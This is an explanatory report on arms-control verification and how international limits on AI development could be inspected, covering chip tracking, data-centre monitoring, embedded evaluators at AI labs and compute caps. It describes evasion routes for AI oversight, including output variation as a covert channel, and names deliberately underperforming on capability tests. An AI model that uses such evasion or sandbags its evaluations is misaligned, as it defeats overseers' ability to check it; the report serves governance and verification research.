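Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies in this way. Some of them changed over time, so there are 29 cases in all.

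| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970, spacecraft before 1970. Best prospects for agreement | Warships, aircraft, artillery, armoured vehicles, cruise missiles. Agreements rely on intelligence or restricted visits |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Production of nuclear material, chemical weapons, biological weapons before 1953. Agreements usually need close inspection or a narrow scope | Cyber weapons, drones, spacecraft since 1970, biotechnology since 1953, motor vehicles. Almost no agreements |

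They call the bottom right-hand corner the dead zone and expect military AI to end up there. The only agreement in that corner is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

Spacecraft are an example of a technology that moved into the dead zone. In the 1960s American intelligence could distinguish scientific satellites from orbiting weapons fairly easily, and in 1967 governments agreed to ban nuclear weapons in orbit without any inspections. By the late 1970s spacecraft could approach and dock with each other, which meant that a craft built to repair satellites could also wreck them. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators kept asking for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans said the Shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to prove it, and they would not let Soviet inspectors near satellites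 that their army, navy and businesses had come to depend on.

Vaynman's two co-written papers give different explanations for why a proposed missile freeze failed in 1964 while the very similar SALT talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe think it mattered more that Soviet missiles had become easier to distinguish from space rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and missiles from similar pads, but by 1970 its missiles were in silos that looked nothing like a space centre. Both changes happened in the same few years, so the case doesn't show which was decisive.

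The classification is also limited as evidence, because it relies on the researchers' own judgement about where each technology belonged and only five cases fall in the dead zone. Governments may not have wanted to limit drones and cyber weapons anyway, since armies find them cheap and useful. But the pattern covers many kinds of weapons over a long period, and records of the anti-satellite talks show that negotiators struggled with these problems.

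For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules on what states do rather than what they own. The 1972 naval agreement on incidents at sea set rules of this kind. But nobody sees a violation of such rules until it has done its damage.

### Why political upheaval can help

Vaynman (2026) uses domestic politics to explain why rivals who have refused an agreement for years suddenly sign one. Technology and military secrets usually change too slowly to explain this. A new leader, a cabinet reshuffle or mass protests can make a rival less sure of what a government will do next. She argues that this uncertainty, which political scientists usually expect to cause conflict, makes arms control more likely in two ways.

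Friendly states often rely on an informal understanding because they see no need for anything more. When one of them goes through an upheaval, the other may want some protection in case its partner changes course. The two then write the understanding down and agree to exchange reports, which Vaynman calls hedging. Enemies normally sign nothing, because each is sure that the other would cheat. An upheaval raises the possibility that the other side might now comply. Trying an agreement, which Vaynman calls risking, then becomes worthwhile if strict inspections limit the damage from being wrong.

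The same reasoning can lead to either route, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that if the partner is honest, an informal understanding is worth 10, an agreement with self-reporting 9 and one with strict inspections 5, because monitoring has drawbacks. If the partner cheats, the losses are 20, 11 and 3 respectively. The table gives the expected value of each option.

| Chance that the other side cheats | Informal understanding | Self-reporting | Strict inspections | Best choice |
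|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5 | 8.0 | 4.6 | Informal understanding |
| 20% | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 | Self-reporting |
| 50% | −5.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | Strict inspections |
| 90% | −17.0 | −9.0 | −2.2 | No agreement |

A friend who becomes less confident moves from the first row to the second and hedges. An enemy moves up from the last row to the third, and takes a risk, when it becomes less certain that it will be cheated. At 50% the enemy still doesn't trust its rival, but it can take the risk without knowing whether the new leader is a reformer.

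Vaynman interprets the INF Treaty as a case of risking, and thinks doubts on both sides probably made it possible. On 10 September 1987, Ronald Reagan and his advisers discussed the unsettled points in the draft, with inspection at the top of the list. They argued over whether the new leaders in Moscow really meant to cooperate. Soviet officials also had doubts. In memos from late 1986, Gorbachev's senior advisers had tried to make sense of Reagan's falling popularity, his party's losses in the midterm elections and the Iran–Contra scandal over secret arms sales.

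This is compatible with the earlier explanation that redesigned inspections made the treaty safe enough to sign. Doubt about the other side gave each government a reason to seek an agreement, and narrower inspections made the terms acceptable. But both happened between 1985 and 1987, so we can't tell from the treaty whether either would have been enough alone.

Vaynman also studies the 1979 peace between Egypt and Israel, the 1999 Lahore Declaration between India and Pakistan, and the 2015 Iran deal. Each came after a new leader took office on at least one side: Menachem Begin in Israel in 1977, Atal Bihari Vajpayee in India in 1998 and Hassan Rouhani in Iran in 2013. Cases like these prove little by themselves, because leaders change often. The United States elects a president every four years, so almost any agreement it signs will come soon before or after an election.

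The statistical part of the book is meant to deal with this. Vaynman compiled a data set of agreements to test whether pairs of states reach them more often when domestic politics is unsettled. She concludes that volatility makes agreements more likely on average. Her comparison is better evidence than the cases, but political upheaval isn't random. An economic crisis can bring down a government and also leave its successor too poor for an arms race. The book came out only in February 2026, so other researchers have had little time to test the result.

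Upheaval can also destroy agreements. The election of 2016 brought in the president who took the United States out of the Iran deal.

### Would they have done it anyway?

A government can comply fully with a treaty without changing its behaviour. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states mostly sign treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. They were replying to scholars who had noticed that states usually comply with treaties even though punishment is rare, and had concluded that enforcement hardly matters. Downs and his colleagues measured a treaty's depth by how far it moves states away from what they would otherwise have done. The deeper a treaty is, the more a state gains by cheating, and the more enforcement the treaty needs.

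The Biological Weapons Convention did little to restrain the United States or the Soviet Union. President Richard Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the United States signed, so the country gave up almost nothing by signing. The Soviet Union also signed, then expanded its programme. Under the INF Treaty, by contrast, both governments destroyed missiles, many of them almost new, and it is hard to believe they would have done so without the treaty.

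Most of the statistical research concerns the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), because it has many members and researchers can compare them with the states outside. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that only North Korea has left, and that no country has built a nuclear weapon while under the treaty and its inspections. This apparent success may partly reflect which countries join, since membership is voluntary and countries that don't want a bomb have good reasons to sign. *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!*, from the Berlin research institute SWP, says the treaty promises the benefits of peaceful nuclear energy to states that forgo nuclear weapons.

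This kind of self-selection can make a useless treaty look effective. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 20 want a bomb. Over ten years, 30% of those 20 and 1% of the other 80 start a weapons programme, whether or not they join the treaty. All 80 join, but only five of the 20 do.

| | Countries | Expected programmes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 85 | 80 × 1% + 5 × 30% = 2.3 | 2.7% |
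| Non-members | 15 | 15 × 30% = 4.5 | 30% |

In this example, members are about eleven times less likely to start a programme, even though the treaty has had no effect. A researcher who knew which countries wanted a bomb could compare the five that joined with the 15 that did not, and would find that 30% of each group started a programme. In reality, nobody has a list of those countries, and governments that want a bomb try hard to hide it.

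### What the corrected figures show

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used data on each country to estimate how likely it was to ratify the NPT in a given year. They then matched members with non-members that had been about equally likely to ratify, and compared the two groups' behaviour. The estimated chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it, a reduction of more than four-fifths.

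Earlier research was less clear. Of the 13 statistical studies Fuhrmann and Lupu listed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant link, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. Very few countries have built nuclear weapons, and historians disagree about when some secret programmes began and ended, so reclassifying a few cases can change a study's result.

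Matching only corrects for differences that researchers can measure. A government's private wish for a bomb is the most important difference and the hardest to measure. Fuhrmann and Lupu checked how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn their finding, and CSIS judges that it would have to be quite strong. That is reassuring, but such a factor could still exist.

South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975, under American pressure, while it was secretly working towards a nuclear bomb. It dropped its plan to buy a French plutonium plant in early 1976, after the United States threatened to withdraw support. American pressure led to both decisions, so a statistical model could easily overstate the treaty's effect.

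Economists and political scientists have other tools for this problem, but they can give conflicting results. Two studies published in 2005 examined a promise by members of the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain payments abroad. Jana von Stein modelled the decision to sign together with the behaviour that followed, and found that most of the apparent effect came from differences between the countries that signed and those that didn't. Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins used matching and found that the promise did constrain the countries that made it. It would be better to find something close to a lottery that pushed some countries to join the NPT for reasons unrelated to their interest in a bomb, but nobody has found a convincing example.

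Comparing members with non-members may also understate the NPT's effect. In the 1960s West German officials saw that inspections could show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give Moscow less reason to attack. If such reassurance also keeps a neighbour outside the treaty from starting a weapons programme, the comparison treats that neighbour's restraint as unrelated to the treaty and makes the treaty look less effective than it is.

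There is much less evidence on treaties that limit conventional weapons. Lippert's *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* (2024) compares 22 agreements since the First World War, looking for combinations of conditions that explain success or failure. These conditions include great-power rivalry, limits on national forces and demilitarised areas. The comparison can help explain why some agreements lasted better than others, but states chose to sign all 22, so it cannot answer Downs and his colleagues' question.

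The NPT probably reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, though by less than the raw comparison suggests. It is unclear how much of the reduction came from the pressure and inspections that accompanied the treaty. There are too few treaties between two great powers to produce comparable figures for them.

### Conditions for an agreement that matters

| Condition | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|
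| Each side can detect a serious violation in time to respond | Strong. Private records from three periods show governments refusing limits they could not check |
| Inspectors learn little else that would help in a war | Fairly strong. The two rounds of INF talks are the clearest test, but researchers chose the cases |
| Outsiders can tell the military version from the civilian one, or the technology has few other uses | Moderate. The pattern holds across 29 cases, which the authors classified themselves |
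| Both sides expect to do better with the limit than in a race | Moderate. The logic is strong, but governments' expectations are hard to measure |
| Political change has made rivals less sure of each other | Tentative. One new data set and a few well-documented cases support it |
| The agreement requires more than its members would have done anyway | Moderate for the NPT, where matched comparisons suggest a large effect. Weak for most other treaties |

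## How AI development could be inspected

Governments have seldom accepted limits they could not check, so a limit on AI would need something inspectors can examine. Models are hard to inspect because a frontier model is a file that may fit on a single hard drive, and the ideas behind it fit in a few research papers. Chips are easier to inspect because they are physical objects, the best ones cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and very few firms can make them. Ansari (2026) adds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, which outsiders can detect, and that anyone with the right records can count the arithmetic operations in a run.

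Inspectors could look for data centres directly or track the chips used in them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes doing both but relies mainly on tracking chips. A secret data centre may be hard to find, and developers are learning to spread one training run across several sites, so each building might look ordinary.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides inspection into three tasks. Inspectors must check that monitored data centres are used within the rules, make sure that every new chip goes to a monitored site, and find hidden capacity, meaning chips or facilities unknown to them that could be used to break the agreement. The paper sorts the measures in eight published proposals by task and finds that the proposals focus mainly on the first.

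### Keeping monitored data centres within the rules

The simplest method, which needs no new technology, is for inspectors to visit a declared data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody removes any. This shows how many chips are there but not what they are computing, because a chip training a forbidden model looks the same as one answering customers' questions.

Inspectors can get some idea of whether a data centre is training AI by measuring its power use and network traffic. Training tends to draw high, steady power, and the chips exchange large amounts of data. Ansari cites software that used such signals to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody in those data centres was trying to fool it. No published study gives the rate of false alarms when inspectors have only power readings. Scher and Thiergart expect this kind of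 classification to be difficult against a state that wants to mislead inspectors.

A more promising proposal may be to restrict what the chips can do. Engineers could put chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still run models that answer questions in text, because text takes little data to send, but they could not easily train a large model together. Inspectors would not need to see any code. However, newer training methods need much less communication between chips, so the restriction may not work for long.

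Engineers could also build the check into the chip. The H100, a widely used accelerator from the American company Nvidia, already has counters that track its arithmetic. But Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and an owner who controls the chip's software might be able to falsify their readings. One proposal would replace them with 10,000 tiny security circuits scattered across each chip. Each circuit would disable part of the chip after an authorised amount of computing. At 40,000 transistors each, the circuits would take up 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that circuits so small leave enough room for defences against physical attack.

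Both governments would also have to trust the manufacturer. Neither China nor the United States would have much reason to rely on a meter inside a chip made by the other. A government laboratory could open and alter a few chips, but Ansari thinks it could hardly alter thousands. The greater worry is a secret flaw added during design or manufacture, because it would affect every chip produced. Ansari's standard for chips resembles the one for seals on nuclear stores, which is that tampering must leave evidence but need not be impossible.

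The most informative check is to repeat some of the computation. The chips' owner declares what each chip did, and inspectors re-run a random sample of those jobs to see whether the results match. For a training run, the owner saves copies of the model weights at intervals. Inspectors can start from one copy and check that the declared data and code produce the next copy.

Inspectors can then account for a data centre's chip-hours. Suppose the centre has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and inspectors have checked the work that used 7 million of them. If a forbidden training run needs 500,000 chip-hours, the remaining 200,000 are too few. After three such months, 600,000 are unaccounted for, which is enough, so inspectors have to keep a running total.

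Re-running work exposes the owner's code and data. The two sides would therefore need a separate data centre that both trusted not to leak this material, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". If doubts remain after all these checks, Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors switch the chips off and confirm that they stay off. This should work even if the more sophisticated methods fail, but it is expensive, and a government is more likely to accept monitoring that lets permitted work continue.

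### Recording everything that enters and leaves

One detailed method watches the boundary of the data centre instead of each chip. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, presented it at ICML, a leading conference on machine learning. It would work as follows:

1. Engineers place a gateway device on every data cable between the data centre and the outside world. Guards or sensors make sure that there is no other connection.
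2. The device removes opportunities for secret signals. It overwrites the parts of each message's technical label that a sender could fill in freely, using random numbers that both sides help to generate, and sends messages on to a fixed schedule.
3. It computes a hash of the contents, a short number that serves as a fingerprint. The same data always give the same hash, almost any change gives a different one, and nobody can practicably work back from the hash to the data.
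4. Only the hashes go to the inspectors, as light along a glass fibre. A splitter sends part of the same light to the owner, who can confirm that nothing else went with them.
5. The owner keeps the original data. Later the inspectors pick hashes at random, and the owner submits the matching data to a secure facility. Computers there check that the data produce the recorded hash and re-run the declared work. The inspectors learn whether everything matched without seeing the data.

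The owner cannot rewrite the records afterwards, because the inspectors already have the hashes. Inspectors can find large-scale cheating by checking a random sample, as they do with nuclear material. If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.999^3200).

The design also avoids a weakness of the sealed boxes used to check warheads, which was that both sides had to trust them. In this design, each side supplies some of the components and monitors the other's through splitters, so the two sides never have to trust the same processor.

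If the checks succeed, they are good evidence that the declared work explains the data that crossed the boundary, but they do not prove that the chips did nothing else. The checks are meant to stop the results of forbidden work from getting out. They are a strong defence against stealing a newly trained model, because its weights are very large, but a weaker one if the owner wants only an answer from a forbidden model, since a valuable answer may be a page long.

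The largest gap comes from the models' own outputs. Because of small rounding differences, a model may not produce exactly the same text twice. The checking computers therefore have to tolerate some variation, and an owner could use that variation to send out information. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues considered, a very large data centre could send out an entire model this way in under three days. Other researchers have made outputs exactly repeatable on identical hardware with identical settings, so it may be possible to close the gap.

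Nobody has yet tested the complete device in hardware. The researchers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, which is very little compared with a data centre. They do not try to solve the separate problem of guarding the building against other connections.

### What works now

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Now | They don't show what the chips compute |
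| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Now | They depend on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Power measurements | Now, for rough checks | Other heavy computing can look like AI training |
| Locating chips remotely | Soon | Anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can fake its location |
| Recording traffic at the boundary | Needs a hardware test | Variation in outputs can carry information |
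| Re-running declared training | Needs research | Both sides must trust the place where it happens |
| Meters inside chips | Needs research | A state may tamper with the chips or their design |

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of checks, each able to verify compliance by itself. One uses features of the chips, and two use outside devices that record network traffic or physical signals such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence agencies. These three could give some assurance with little preparation, but cheats could probably get round the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress. Relying on people has some historical support, since a defector revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme.

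Ansari rated 20 hardware measures and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Fully developing secure on-chip features could take 18 months to four years, and it could take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began in 2026, enough chips would therefore be in use between about 2031 and 2034. Scher and Thiergart warned in November 2024 that most methods needed years of research, and in April 2026 Ansari judged that this was still true of on-chip meters and proof of training.

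Scher and Thiergart remain hopeful because governments can often make up for missing technology by granting more access. An inspector who may enter any room and question any engineer has less need for sophisticated monitoring chips. But access is what rivals have been most reluctant to grant, so the main benefit of better technology would be to reduce how much access an agreement requires.

### Following new chips from the factory

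Production of leading AI accelerators depends on a handful of companies. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to fast memory. Only SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea, and Micron, in the United States, make that memory.

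An inspector at a packaging plant could record each chip's identity as it left and check that it arrived at a monitored data centre. This would be much easier than searching for chips later. American inspectors did something similar at the gate of the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk.

Chips could go missing afterwards, so some proposals include a remote check on their location. A server sends the chip a challenge that it can answer only with its secret key, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is less than 300 km from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years.

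Koopmanschap and Barten think this task is technically possible today, because governments could stop production at the few plants involved if tracking failed. They also doubt that anyone could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips. But they leave out legal, commercial and political obstacles, which seem much harder to overcome here than the engineering ones. Halting TSMC's production, for example, would seriously affect everyone who buys its chips.

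China also has a strong motive to end its dependence on foreign suppliers, and an agreement would have to cover its own chip factories. Experts disagree about how far behind those factories are. Some of the assessments that Ansari reviews put China generations behind in the most advanced chipmaking equipment, while another reports that Chinese chips are approaching recent Western designs. If China's factories catch up before secure chips are widely used, governments will lose much of their leverage over who adopts secure chips.

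### Finding chips that nobody declared

The best public count of AI chips comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

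Inspectors could know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate facilities, but the ones it found hold only 15% of the total, or about 3 million chips. It looked only for large sites, so governments with more staff and better sources would presumably find more.

An agreement would fill much of the gap by requiring owners to declare their chips. Inspectors could then compare the declarations with the number of chips factories made, much as UN inspectors checked Iraq's imports of growth medium. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that roughly a million chips would remain unaccounted for after more tracing. A hidden cluster could therefore contain at most about a million chips, though this estimate is not evidence that one exists.

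Satellites, informants and intelligence agencies would have to find the remaining chips. Satellites can reliably identify data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100 chips, mainly by their cooling equipment.

| Size in H100 chips | Power | What shows from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | A large cooling plant, unusual for a building of that size |
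| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive |

The 10-megawatt figure comes from one public analysis, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four of the smaller ones in its sample. Four cases are too few to set a precise limit, and intelligence agencies may do better. Sites would be harder to find if a state tried to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think facilities at the upper end of that range would be hard to conceal.

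Searching for smaller sites also produces more false leads. According to estimates from 2023, between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide used more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 used more than 0.1 megawatts. If a survey flagged one in every hundred innocent sites, inspectors would have to rule out up to about 13 sites in the first group and up to 300 in the second. Millions of ordinary businesses also use about as much power as a 100-chip site.

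This is why detection weakens first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. In the first two tasks, inspectors already know about the chips and can check them one by one. A lower threshold means more sites and higher costs, but the methods still work. A hidden site, however, is noticeable only if it is large. The 4.5 million untraced chips could make up at most 45 clusters of 100,000, but as many as 4,500 clusters of 1,000. Small clusters also employ fewer people who might reveal them.

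Two trends could make AI development harder to inspect. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, and new training methods let distant sites train a model together over ordinary internet connections. Start-ups have used such methods to train models with up to 10 billion weights across several continents. These models are far from the frontier, and it is unclear whether the methods can keep up with it.

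Koopmanschap and Barten still don't conclude that research should concentrate on detection, because the other two tasks may be easier to improve. Tracking new chips would also help with the hidden ones. If every new chip went to a monitored site, any secret stock would stop growing, and its chips would gradually wear out or become outdated. A shared record of chip sales is worth starting before any agreement exists, because each year without one adds to the number of chips that inspectors might later have to find.

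### Inspectors inside AI companies

There is no international inspection of AI data centres yet. The nearest thing to resident inspectors is a team of six from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic, an American AI company, announced on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving the team "employee-like access". Its members have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

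Anthropic's staff may talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require it to remove information in narrow categories set in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because bank examiners have legal powers and the bank does not choose them.

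OpenAI began with much tighter terms. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher, and OpenAI's staff accompanied them on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

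On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own subject. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

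Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, makes the same complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

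### What the assessors could establish

METR had reviewed Anthropic's work before receiving the new access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, the possibility that its models pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, among other things, that the models are unlikely to be very capable of acting in secret, and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

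METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It had much less confidence in the safeguards and the training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not sure that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested. This gave some reassurance about those models, but because it rested mainly on their limited capabilities, such reassurance weakens as models become more capable.

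Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions after it read the draft.

More access produced more evidence, but the public saw only part of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, including where it disagreed with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but says they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold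 for AI that speeds up AI research.

### When the inspector comes from a rival state

A company that invites assessors chooses them, negotiates what they may see, and can refuse to renew the arrangement. Inspectors under a treaty would need rights that the inspected government could not withdraw whenever their questions became awkward. Apollo and METR assess whether a model is dangerous and whether its safeguards work, but treaty inspectors would first have to establish that they were looking at all the chips. That would include checking for secret government data centres, which a small team cannot detect from an office.

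Secrecy is a bigger obstacle when states inspect each other. Anthropic can show METR sensitive research because METR does not build competing models and has agreed not to reveal what it sees. A Chinese inspector at Anthropic, or an American one at a Chinese laboratory, could take home the kind of information that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. Redacting the inspector's report would not solve this, because the inspector would already have seen the evidence. Withholding the evidence from the inspector could make an honest government look guilty, as Saddam Hussein's refusals did.

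The two kinds of inspection could still work together. Each country's own assessors could examine its companies in depth, while foreign inspectors checked narrower facts, such as the number of chips in a building or whether a sample of hashes matched. Each government would need some reason to believe the other's assessors. Koopmanschap and Barten do not settle how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. A company's promise to let its assessors publish would not be enough for a foreign government if the company's own government could overrule that promise.

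## What a limit on AI could count, and how long it would hold

A limit on AI, like the older limits on weapons, would have to count a proxy for the danger. A good proxy would rise with the danger and be hard to fake for as long as the limit lasted. The main proposals use training compute, the number of chips, a measured ability, or the time between model generations.

| What the limit counts | Does it track danger? | Who could measure it? | Easiest way round it |
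|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly, and less well each year | Inspectors with access to chips and records | Better algorithms |
| Number of chips | Loosely, since the same chips also serve customers | Inspectors, by counting | Undeclared chips |
| Measured ability | Most directly, if the test is good | Mostly the developer | Doing badly on the test |
| Time between generations | No, it only slows the approach | People inside the company | Presenting a large step as several small ones |

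### A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 relies mainly on compute thresholds. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The aim is to prevent the development of AI much smarter than people until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades.

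That limit is far below the frontier, since the largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than 10^26 FLOP. It is even below the compute used to train some models that anyone can download, such as R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). People could keep using existing models but not train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and they think a limit set too high would do enormous harm.

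The draft also bans anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip did 10^15 useful operations a second, which is a generous assumption, the 16 together would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24.

Better algorithms could let developers get round both rules, so the draft also restricts research that would advance frontier AI or make the agreement harder to verify. It relies on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. This restriction is probably the hardest part to enforce, because a new idea leaves nothing physical to inspect, and it would also stop some useful work. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan gives up beneficial AI, ends the American lead and risks leaking secrets through inspections. They believed it would have been technically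 sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, but saw no political will to do so.

### How quickly a compute cap decays

Suppose a dangerous model would take k times as much compute as the cap allows, and that better algorithms make training g times as efficient each year. After t years the same model takes only k/g^t times the cap. It fits under the cap once g^t equals k, so the cap holds for

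t = ln k / ln g years

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, if k is 100, the cap holds for ln(100)/ln(6), or about 2.6 years.

| Dangerous level ÷ cap (k) | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 1.0 year |
| 100 | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 2.0 years |
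| 1,000 | 10.0 years | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 3.0 years |

If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, making the cap ten times stricter extends its life by only 1.3 years. Slowing algorithmic progress would extend it further. If research restrictions cut g from 6 to 1.5, a margin of 100 would last more than eleven years, which is why the draft treaty needs those restrictions.

The margin may also be smaller than negotiators think. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) adds that many used considerably less. If a dangerous model would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a cap of 10^24 FLOP leaves only a 20-fold margin, which lasts about 1.7 years at a sixfold annual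 rate.

The disclosure caused some alarm on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) points out that one plan for an international slowdown would let researchers publish better algorithms, on the assumption that governments would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models take less compute than outsiders believed, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. Another user replied that the disclosure covered only "most" of the models, so the strongest ones may have used more than 10^26. That seems right, so the disclosure shows that capable models can be trained with less than 10^26, but not how much compute the strongest ones used.

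A threshold that triggers scrutiny rather than a ban decays in the same way. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs of training compute could miss capable models, and that reliance on it had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. Anthropic had supported that threshold as a starting point in a Californian law. Since June it has proposed 10^25 instead, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most rivals', because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

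Governments could keep lowering a cap as algorithms improve, and the draft treaty allows for this. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 5 × 10^21 after three years, which is less than the draft lets anyone use without approval. Violations would then need so few chips that inspectors might not find them. Koopmanschap and Barten call the level at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". A hidden site with 100 H100s doesn't look distinctive from outside, but on the same generous assumption about speed, it could already reach 10^24 FLOP in about four months. A low cap therefore depends heavily on governments knowing where the chips are before they adopt the cap.

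### Would a cap slow the algorithms too?

The formula treats g as fixed, but researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a cap on compute might lower g. If the cap halved g from 6 to 3, a margin of 100 would last 4.2 years instead of 2.6.

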